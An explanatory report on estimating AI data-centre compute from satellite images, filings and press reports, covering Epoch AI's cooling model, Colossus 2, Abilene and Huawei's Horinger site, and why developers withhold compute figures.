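Epoch AI calculates the server power for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the other computing equipment.

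The estimates for Omaha show how much depends on the type of chip, which Epoch AI usually has to infer from the owner's recent purchases:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power (megawatts) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 401,000 |

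All five buildings have the same IT power, but the last should have ten times the performance of the first because Epoch AI expects it to hold much newer TPUs. The buildings might look identical from above. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with the newest ones, the site's compute would rise sharply, but the satellite images might not change.

### How large the errors are

The amount of heat a cooling unit removes can vary widely with how its owner runs it, especially the fan speed. Product specifications suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not found errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had another reference, such as an estimate of IT power from a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference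 value.

That record probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the largest error was greater before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI's broader error estimate, a factor of 1.4 or less in four cases out of five, is a safer guide. If the model estimates 100 megawatts, this implies a four-in-five chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook rows of large fans on air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a closed loop in which 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, cool the water without evaporating it.

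Epoch AI now estimates the building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the mistaken figure. If all 172 fans serve that building, each supports about 2.1 megawatts of computing equipment. At Omaha, the model assigns 15 megawatts of cooling to each evaporative tower fan, even though those fans are slightly smaller. Cooling capacity and IT power aren't quite the same measure, but the gap is large enough to explain how one wrong label could produce such a large error.

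The new estimate is close to the 337.6 megawatts reported in CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*. It corrects the mistake, but it isn't evidence that the cooling model now handles this type of cooling well, because it draws on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips rather than on that model.

### Reconciling six sources at Abilene

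Stargate Abilene is unusually well documented. Its developer, Crusoe, published the power capacity and the number of GPUs. An air permit application for the first two buildings includes blueprints, and the construction company Mortensen described the substations. Analysts can also count the gas turbines beside the site and the 24-fan chillers around the buildings.

The six resulting estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building. Some spread is expected because the sources describe different things. A substation may have room for growth, on-site turbines may supply only part of the load, and a company may install more chillers than it normally needs. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy and consistent value instead of averaging the six. That is well below the midpoint of the range, about 165.

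The choice fits Crusoe's figure of 103 megawatts of IT power per building, since 147 ÷ 103 is 1.43, close to the usual peak PUE of 1.4. Oracle's matching figure may not be independent, because both companies may have been quoting the building's design. Still, the agreement makes the higher estimates hard to believe.

### Dating the start of operation

A site's capacity on a given date also depends on which buildings are operating. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to install and connect the racks. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence that it is in place.

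Epoch AI used parked cars to help estimate when buildings at the Abilene data centre would start operating. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in satellite images, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 megawatts were operational, about enough for two buildings. Epoch AI therefore estimates a start date of late May for Buildings 3 and 4, two months after they looked finished.

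Forecasts are harder to get right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that the first phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin would be working in March 2026, and Microsoft announced that it was operational on 16 April. The same article predicted that Abilene would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, and the last two came into use only around the start of November.

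Images are especially useful for checking a builder's account of its progress. FAS followed a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. In October 2024, Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In late April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken on 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. What appeared to be the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". By April it had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

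### Huawei's Horinger site

Most sites in Epoch AI's survey are in the United States, where many local governments put permits online. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the cooling model to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips and left it out. The other two zones contain four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, and the model estimates their IT power capacity at 286 megawatts.

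Next, Epoch AI looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured smears around the fans. Moving blades leave these smears because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth had only recently passed a completion check, according to a local government notice, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives late December 2026 as its expected start date.

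A building with enough cooling for 100 megawatts of computers may still have empty racks. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development, the Horinger New Area. This lowers the total for all four buildings to about 216 megawatts, including 170 for the three working ones. The percentage covers the whole area, so the estimate would be too low if Huawei has filled more of its racks than its neighbours have.

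Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, and the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate implies that about 11% of all the 910Cs sold had gone to Horinger, which they consider plausible. That share is a weak check on the estimate, because they used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

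Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the compute of the world's largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. They used an estimate of 1.11 million H100e for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI raised to 1.48 million later in November, lowering the percentage to about 5.5%. Even the top of Horinger's interval is less than a tenth of the newer figure, so the conclusion that Horinger is far smaller does not depend on an exact estimate of its chips.

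Comparisons between Chinese sites are much less certain. Cottier and Bye named only two sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is a campus of the data centre company VNET, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts at 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than the estimate for Horinger but within that estimate's interval. The other is Huawei's site in Wuhu, where the revised estimate is only 53,000 H100e. Horinger shows that the method can produce a useful estimate without a US-style permit, but it is a poorer test of accuracy than Omaha, where the permit supplied a figure to compare with the model's.

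### Coverage and what stays hidden

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the calculation divides the compute at the surveyed sites by a world total estimated from chip sales, and both figures are uncertain.

The survey's coverage has grown quickly. At its launch in November 2025, Epoch AI's survey included 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it included 86 sites and an estimated 44%. By the end of November it included 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, but coverage had risen by only about two percentage points since September. The world total was also growing, so the survey has to keep expanding to cover the same share.

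The surveyed sites are unrepresentative because Epoch AI favours large data centres that opened in 2024 or later, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States to improve geographical balance. Doubling each owner's surveyed compute would therefore misstate who owns the world's chips. The site data and the ownership data also depend on each other in places. The ownership figures for xAI come from its data centres, as do some of those for Amazon, while the site estimates often use ownership data to infer chip types. Epoch AI avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts, but the two datasets can't serve as a full check on each other.

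Analysts miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. Some large buildings are hard to measure even after they are found. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't apply. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

Satellite images can't show the chips inside a finished building. According to FAS, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that this limits what the images can reveal about computing power, because the number and type of chips and their power use are all hard to determine. FAS accepts that the chips are hidden but considers the images good enough for broad estimates of a site's capacity. Images taken during construction might also show how many rows of racks a building will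 hold. FAS's support for the cooling model is not fully independent, since its report's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis. Thermal images could eventually help show which buildings are running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can detect heat in patches 3.5 metres across.

Images don't identify the tenant either. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* notes two new buildings under construction at that campus, but it is unclear whether they are for Microsoft. Google DeepMind's use of Omaha is marked "speculative", and ByteDance is only "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at VNET's campus. This is a serious gap for studies of concentration, because an analyst can measure a building well and still not know which company's holdings to add it to.

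SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial dataset, tracks more than 6,000 data centres using property records, permits, freedom of information requests and satellite images read with the help of software. A separate model for China covers more than 1,000. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) put China's data centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts and noted that published estimates differed by a factor of 15. These totals include ordinary data centres, so they aren't comparable with the 15.7 gigawatts at Epoch AI's 99 sites.

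SemiAnalysis reports that it reviews every site dozens of times a year. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%. This stability does not show that the forecast is accurate, and outsiders have little chance to check it because the company sells the model to institutions as a spreadsheet, separately from its newsletter. Epoch AI publishes its estimates and methods for free. The SemiAnalysis model does include details that the images lack, since it names the companies using individual buildings and divides OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity between training and inference.

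## What announcements and press reports can establish

Announcements, leaks and press reports often reveal who uses a data centre, what its chips cost or what its owner plans to build next, which satellite images seldom show. But a headline number may refer to a goal, an order, a building site or a working machine, and confusing these can make a company's holdings look several times larger than they are.

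### The stages of a capacity claim

Capacity passes through several stages before an AI developer can use it, and SpaceX's data centres include examples of each. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, described the Colossus 2 site while much of it was still unbuilt. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), also published by SemiAnalysis, covered SpaceX's later plans.

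| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The company has stated a goal | SpaceX's target of about 13 gigawatts in 2027 |
| Contracted | The company has signed for chips, power or space, or with a customer | Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month |
| Financed | Lenders or investors have committed the money | Colossus 2's chips had not reached this stage in September 2025 |
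| Under construction | Builders are at work | 3.6 gigawatts across SpaceX's sites in November 2026 |
| Powered | Electricity and cooling are in place | About 350 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 in January 2026 |
| Fitted with chips | Racks of chips are in the building | The first racks at Colossus 2 in July 2025 |
| Operating | The chips can run customers' or the owner's work | 239 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2 in January 2026 |
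| Assigned to a user | A known company has the use of the chips | All 340 megawatts of Colossus 1, used by Anthropic |

The stages don't always come in this order. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Nvidia had allocated chips to xAI before xAI had raised the money to pay for them. SpaceX also starts constructing some buildings before it has secured all the electricity they need. Knuhtsen and colleagues identified more than 9 gigawatts of planned data centres but only a little over 8 gigawatts of power under SpaceX's control.

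Contracts also vary in how firmly they bind the parties. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reported that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

### Colossus 2 from claim to operation

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reproduces the post and Epoch AI's reply of 19 January. Epoch AI had found only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity in satellite images, too little to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power even in winter. It expected the site to reach 1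 gigawatt by May.

Even 350 megawatts was more than the computers needed at the time, because cooling equipment can be installed before the chips it will cool. The power and performance figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, except those for October 2026, which come from Winer (2026), *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, which reports Epoch AI's newer estimate. Facility power in October 2026 was about 1.35 times IT power, and the table applies the same ratio to the earlier dates.

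| Date | IT power (megawatts) | Facility power (megawatts) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 | about 320 | 278,000 |
| January 2026 | 239 | about 320 | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 | about 660 | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 | about 1,280 | 1,112,000 |
| October 2026 | 1,246 | about 1,680 | 1,475,000 |

Musk's claim overstated the site's working capacity by a factor of about three in facility power and four in IT power. The April upgrade was also late, since facility power did not pass 1.5 gigawatts until after mid-June. The claim that the site was first is also doubtful, because Epoch AI later listed Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the first to reach a gigawatt.

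The post was a much better guide to what SpaceX was going to build. Facility power passed 1 gigawatt between April and June, which fits Epoch AI's forecast of May. IT power passed 1 gigawatt between June and October. The June estimate corresponds to 440,000 Blackwell GPUs and the October estimate to about 580,000, so the site reached 550,000 between those months. Images from January had already shown that the goal was realistic. In them, according to Epoch AI, one large array of cooling fans was almost complete and two more appeared to be under construction.

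The site had been one company's training cluster, but several companies were using it by the time it had a gigawatt of IT power. Besides Anthropic and Cursor, Winer lists Reflection, another AI company, as a user.

SpaceX described the site more carefully when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, claims about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power" for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. The filing also calls SpaceX's cluster "gigawatt-scale", but its glossary applies that term to anything *designed* for about a gigawatt or more, so a cluster could qualify before most of its chips arrived.

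The combined gigawatt is hard to reproduce from the filing's details. SpaceX described two clusters at Colossus 2 as online, one with 210 megawatts and the other with 220. Colossus 1's 340 megawatts of IT power corresponds to about 300 megawatts of server power, which brings the total to around 730 megawatts. The rest probably came from the next expansion of Colossus 2, which SpaceX expected to add more than 400 megawatts "once fully operational".

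Epoch AI used the filing's description of that expansion for its June estimate of 946 megawatts, then checked the estimate against the equipment on site. The cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the generators about 900. The estimate therefore relies partly on SpaceX's own account, though the equipment makes it credible.

Analysts' headlines can also overstate their evidence. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in their article's full headline, but in the text they counted 119 cooling units, enough for roughly 200 megawatts, or a fifth of a gigawatt. The headline was based on their forecast of the site's growth.

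### The price of Abilene's chips

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. That is $100,000 a chip. Epoch AI notes that GB200 racks, including networking, typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, which would make the total about $20 billion.

An obvious explanation is that each "chip" was a superchip with two GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) described the order that way. Oracle would then have been buying 800,000 GPUs at a normal price of $50,000 each.

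The site's power supply makes this unlikely. A Blackwell GPU needs about 2,090 watts of IT power:

800,000 × 2,090 watts ≈ 1.67 gigawatts

400,000 × 2,090 watts ≈ 0.84 gigawatts

The reports gave Abilene's planned power as 1.2 gigawatts. With cooling and other building loads included, 400,000 GPUs would need almost exactly that much, while 800,000 would need more even before counting cooling. The finished site's eight buildings hold an estimated 50,400 GPUs each, or about 403,000 in total, which fits the lower count.

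The reported number of chips was therefore about right if it meant GPUs, but the reported price was too high. Epoch AI cites another press report that supports the lower price. It describes a Google order for 400,000 GB200s worth about $15 billion, less than half the figure for Oracle.

The $40 billion may have covered more than chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At those rates, a data centre with 400,000 GPUs would cost about $32 billion, including about $22 billion for hardware. The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility* reported that Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned the facility and had raised $15 billion. Adding that to the estimated hardware cost gives $37 billion, so the newspaper's sources may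 have quoted the budget for the whole project. Epoch AI suggests that the sum could also have included a later expansion, but nobody has confirmed either explanation.

The purchase described in the report also took a long time to become working capacity. The 400,000-GPU phase was still unfinished in April 2026, and the last buildings came into use around the start of November. An analyst who added the chips to Oracle's holdings in May 2025 would have counted about 1 million H100e too early, some of them by well over a year.

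### Meta's purchase plan

Meta's unconfirmed plan to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024 is sometimes cited as if the company had carried it out. Omdia estimates that Meta bought 224,000, about a third fewer than planned. According to Epoch AI, Meta also aimed for a total stock equivalent to 600,000 Hoppers by the end of that year.

Omdia's estimate does not prove that Meta fell short. Analysts can't see all of Nvidia's sales, and Epoch AI notes that Meta may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells than it had expected. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also written that the company's infrastructure would include 350,000 H100s "by the end of this year", a total that would include chips Meta already owned. If Meta began 2024 with 126,000 H100s, buying another 224,000 would have been enough.

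The announcement is good evidence that Meta intended to become one of the largest owners of AI chips. It can't establish how many Meta bought in 2024, and 340,000 is only one possibility within a wide range.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, shows how readers can misunderstand a precise and apparently honest figure. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gave the cost of training the V3 model:

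2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million

The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The main phase of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which works out at 54 days. This agrees with the report's statement that the phase took less than two months.

When DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, many commentators treated the $5.6 million as the full cost of developing them. The report had explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments from that figure. The figure also left out salaries, and it was based on an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, not the price of buying them.

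Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 10–23% of three other developers' spending on research compute. If the same was true of V3, the total, including the spending that the figure omits, was roughly $24–56 million.

Two outside estimates of DeepSeek's chips gave similar totals but different mixes of models. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that sold training data to DeepSeek's American competitors, said in January 2025, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, but it believed that only 10,000 were H100s, another 10,000 were H800s, and about 30,000 were H20s, a much slower model for the Chinese market.

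The two estimates sound alike but imply very different amounts of computing power. An H20's dense 8-bit speed is 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 H100e, so SemiAnalysis's mixture comes to about 24,500 H100e, half of Wang's figure. DeepSeek's report supports neither total. It establishes that the company had access to at least 2,048 H800s but doesn't give the number of other chips it had.

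In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed a little more in a *Nature* paper about its R1 model. Turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, using 512 H800s. The company also acknowledged that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory experiments. These disclosures clarify the cost of individual runs, but the figures for DeepSeek's total stock of chips are still outside estimates.

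### When several reports share one origin

Many articles about the Abilene purchase appear to confirm each other, but Kachwala's Reuters article, *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips for OpenAI's US data* (2025), summarised the Financial Times report, which cited several people familiar with the matter. Kachwala wrote that OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

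Other outlets repeated the story in firmer language. Reuters wrote that Oracle "will spend" the money, while Tom's Hardware wrote in *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion in Nvidia AI* that it had "reportedly purchased" the chips. The headline of Ali (2025), *Oracle signs $40 billion deal for 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips to power*, described a signed deal, though Ali listed only the Financial Times as a source. heise online called the chips "GPUs" in *Oracle to buy Nvidia GPUs for OpenAI for 40 billion dollars*, which happened to fit the finished site but removed the ambiguity without new evidence. These articles count as one piece of evidence because none of their writers had separate access to the deal.

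Musk's January post spread in the same way. Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world to exceed the 1* and Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* both reported the gigawatt as achieved. *xAI Colossus Hits 2 GW*, a post by the data centre services company Introl, credited the site with 2 gigawatts and about 555,000 GPUs, based on Musk's disclosures. That is about 3,600 watts per GPU, far more than a Blackwell needs even with its share of the cooling.

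Research organisations can pass on errors as well. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, stated that the European Union has about 2 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, using numbers from a public database, Europe2031.ai. When Winer added up the database's entries, EU countries accounted for only 1,074 megawatts, and Norway, Iceland, the United Kingdom and Switzerland for the other 980. Citing Bruegel and the database as two sources would count the same evidence twice.

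Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when each has made its own observation. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 cooling units at Colossus 2 on 22 August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from 8 September. Both concluded that the units could support about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later gave a figure of 210 megawatts for the first cluster, which independently confirms these estimates because it came from the builder's own knowledge of the site.

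### What each kind of source can establish

The table ranks public sources by how much they usually reveal about the compute a company has now. The order would differ for other questions. For instance, an executive's post may be the earliest evidence of a new plan.

| Source | Can establish | Cannot establish | How its author gains | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Past spending, signed contracts and sometimes a site's chips and power | Most purchases by site or customer, or whether plans will succeed | Better terms from investors and lenders | Strong for past events |
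| Earnings calls | Total capex, spending plans and rough customer shares | Purchases by a single customer | A higher share price | Fairly strong for past events |
| Analysts' estimates | A plausible range based on several kinds of evidence | The exact chips or tenants in a building | Subscriptions, funding and reputation | Moderate, higher if others can check the method |
| Leaks | Figures that a company would not publish | Whether the figures are complete, current or fair | Influence over investors or rivals | Moderate if the document is genuine |
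| Press reports | That an order, plan or negotiation probably exists | That the company completed it | Readers for the outlet, influence for unnamed sources | Moderate for plans, weak for capacity |
| Supplier press releases | That a deal exists and which products it covers | How many chips are installed and when | Sales and an appearance of strong demand | Weak for quantities |
| Executives' posts | What the company wants or plans to build | How much is operating | Attention from investors, customers and recruits | Weak for present capacity |

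Filings rank highest because false statements in them can lead to lawsuits and penalties, but companies still choose much of what to include. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure as* found that SpaceX had put the cost of Colossus 2's first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt in an earlier draft of its filing. In the 1 June version, SpaceX said only that construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

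The deleted number shows why readers need to know what a figure includes, even when it comes from a reliable document. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the two clusters' 430 megawatts would cost about $1.2 billion. Morningstar compared this with Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month and suggested that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. But the draft figure almost certainly excluded the chips. The draft's industry benchmark was only about four times as high, which is close to the usual cost of the buildings alone. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $18.6 billion with both clusters and their chips in place, or about 15 months of Anthropic's payments.

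Supplier announcements are often vague about quantities. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said in October 2022 that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100 and H100 GPUs. The announcement is useful evidence that Oracle was becoming a significant buyer, but "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 chips or 90,000, and no delivery date was given.

Leaks can be more exact than announcements and still mislead. OpenAI, for example, had an interest in making a rival look small when it wrote its memo on Anthropic's power. Whoever leaks a document may have a separate motive, such as helping or hurting a company that is raising money.

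Analysts who sell their work benefit from appearing early and confident. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis's paying clients had heard of a possible 5–10 gigawatt order about six weeks before Musk announced his 10-gigawatt goal for 2027. They also cited the 2025 headline about Colossus 2 as evidence of their track record. The early warning suggests SemiAnalysis has good contacts among suppliers. But the article was also an advertisement for the firm's data, and outsiders can't tell how many similar leads came to nothing.

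### How to read a new claim

A reader can check most announcements in six steps:

1. Find the earliest source, and note its exact words and date. Treat later articles as the same evidence unless they add an observation or document of their own.
2. Identify the stage. "Will", "ordered", "under construction" and "operational" describe very different amounts of usable compute.
3. Pin down the unit and the boundary. Check whether the power is IT or facility power, whether a GB200 means one GPU or two, and whether the number covers one site or several. Note who owns the chips and who uses them.
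4. Convert the claim into other units. Dollars per GPU and watts per GPU quickly expose many mistakes.
5. Ask how the author gains, then look for evidence from someone with a different interest or from physical equipment.
6. Record a dated range, and return to it when the promised date has passed.

Musk's post of 6 December 2026 illustrates the steps. In the post, which Winer quotes, Musk said that Colossus 2 would be "~double that number within ~30 days", referring to Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 megawatts of IT power. That implies about 2.5 gigawatts by early January 2027. The claim is a statement of intent, and Musk did not say which buildings or chips would supply the increase.

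Another 1,246 megawatts would require roughly 550,000 to 600,000 more Blackwell GPUs and exceed the 1,007 megawatts that the site had added in the previous year. Epoch AI based its estimate on images from 28 October. Some of the new chips may have started running since then, so SpaceX may have had more than 30 days to install them. Even so, Epoch AI projected only 1,776 megawatts for the first quarter of 2027.

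The electricity supply is also uncertain. At the site's current ratio of facility power to IT power, doubling would take about 1,680 megawatts more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reported that Musk said on 29 November that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility, would bring almost 1 gigawatt. The utility had given no size or date for such a connection, and its last documented approval was for a little over 100 megawatts. Even if Musk was right, SpaceX would still need about 700 megawatts from turbines or other sources.

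Musk's January claim was right about the direction of growth but months early. The figure to record for Colossus 2 is 1,246 megawatts of IT power on 28 October 2026, until new images or a filing show more. The 2.5 gigawatt figure is a target to check in January 2027.

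## Why developers withhold compute figures, and what the law makes them report

Outsiders have to test claims like Musk's because AI developers now keep most of the exact figures to themselves. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that training the model took a total of about 3.14 × 10²³ operations on Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster. In March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the hardware, training compute and model size, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

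Google disclosed less about its compute two months later. In its 2022 PaLM paper, it had reported training the model on 6,144 TPUs. In the PaLM 2 report, it said only that the largest PaLM 2 model was smaller than PaLM and used more training compute.

### What the Transparency Index found

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main AI model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Training compute was among the most opaque subjects, along with training data and how people use the models. Nine indicators cover compute:

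| Company | Compute indicators met (out of 9) | Overall score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9 | 95 |
| Writer | 9 | 72 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | 2 | 66 |
| Meta | 2 | 31 |
| Google | 1 | 41 |
| Amazon | 1 | 39 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 26 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 35 |
| Mistral | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 14 |

The average compute score was 26%, but it would have been 12% without IBM and Writer, which build much smaller models than the leading developers. Only those two met the indicators for the computation used in the final training run and for the total including experiments. Nine companies said who provided their compute, which was the only one of the nine compute indicators that more than half of the companies met. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each earned their single point by saying that they used their own clusters. The companies that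 disclosed the least about their compute trained the models that used the most, by Epoch AI's estimates.

Even a perfect score reveals little about a company's holdings. The indicators cover the hardware, time, energy and water used for one model, and how the company divided compute among the teams that built it, but not the total number of chips the company owns or rents.

The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, replaced 55 and made several of the rest stricter. They also added companies that disclose very little. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. For the others, including Anthropic, the researchers had to search for public information, which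 tends to produce lower scores. The 2025 edition is the latest on the project's page.

Some companies did withdraw information, though. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, but in 2025 it gave no answer. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training computation. Meta had earlier said it used 16,000 A100s, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours. That total could come from 10,000 chips running for 31 days or 100,000 running for three, so it doesn't show how large the cluster was.

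### Reasons companies have given

Developers most often cite competition as their reason for withholding compute figures. Anthropic told the Index that it withheld information on 27 indicators "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that a model's training computation, together with its number of parameters, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

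The arithmetic supports Google's point. For a standard language model, researchers use this approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Suppose a rival learned that a model had 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train (both numbers are invented). The rival could divide 10²⁵ by 6 × 10¹¹, six times the parameter count, to estimate that the model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). That would reveal how the developer had balanced model size against the amount of data, which the developer may have needed many expensive experiments to work out. Denain and Wu note that if most research spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost.

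This is a good reason to withhold the training computation of a particular model, but a much weaker reason to withhold a company's total number of chips, which doesn't reveal how the company designed any one model. Rivals can also estimate some of what a company keeps secret, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's capacity. DeepSeek published the chips, GPU-hours, parameters and tokens for its V3 model and remained a serious competitor, though it may have less to protect because it lets anyone download its models.

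Google also cited security, saying exact figures could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. A count of operations contains none of a model's code or parameters, so the risk must come mainly from combining it with other details. But Google and Anthropic told the Index how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can disclose some information about sensitive subjects with little or no loss of security.

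Another explanation, from Google, was that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects. That is a fair objection for water or carbon but not for chips, which a company has to track for its accounts. Among the companies that declined to take part, one said it was not an AI developer and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

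### Reasons outsiders infer

Other motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

A developer might hide how much computing capacity it has in order to get better prices. If a cloud company knew that a customer was short of chips, it could charge more. Anthropic's expensive short-term compute in 2026 shows how much an urgent buyer can pay. A supplier already knows what it has sold to a customer, so the useful secret is how much the customer can get elsewhere. The same motive could explain why SpaceX deleted a construction cost from its listing documents, since customers could use the number to argue for lower rents. No company has confirmed that it withholds figures for this reason.

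Confidentiality clauses are a better-documented reason for withholding figures. US securities rules let a listed company black out parts of the contracts it files if those parts are not material to investors and the company normally keeps them private. Partly because of discussions with companies, the Index lets a developer earn a point without giving a figure if it says clearly that a contract forbids disclosure. Such clauses could partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, withhold compute figures, but they explain less about Google, which owns most of the chips it uses.

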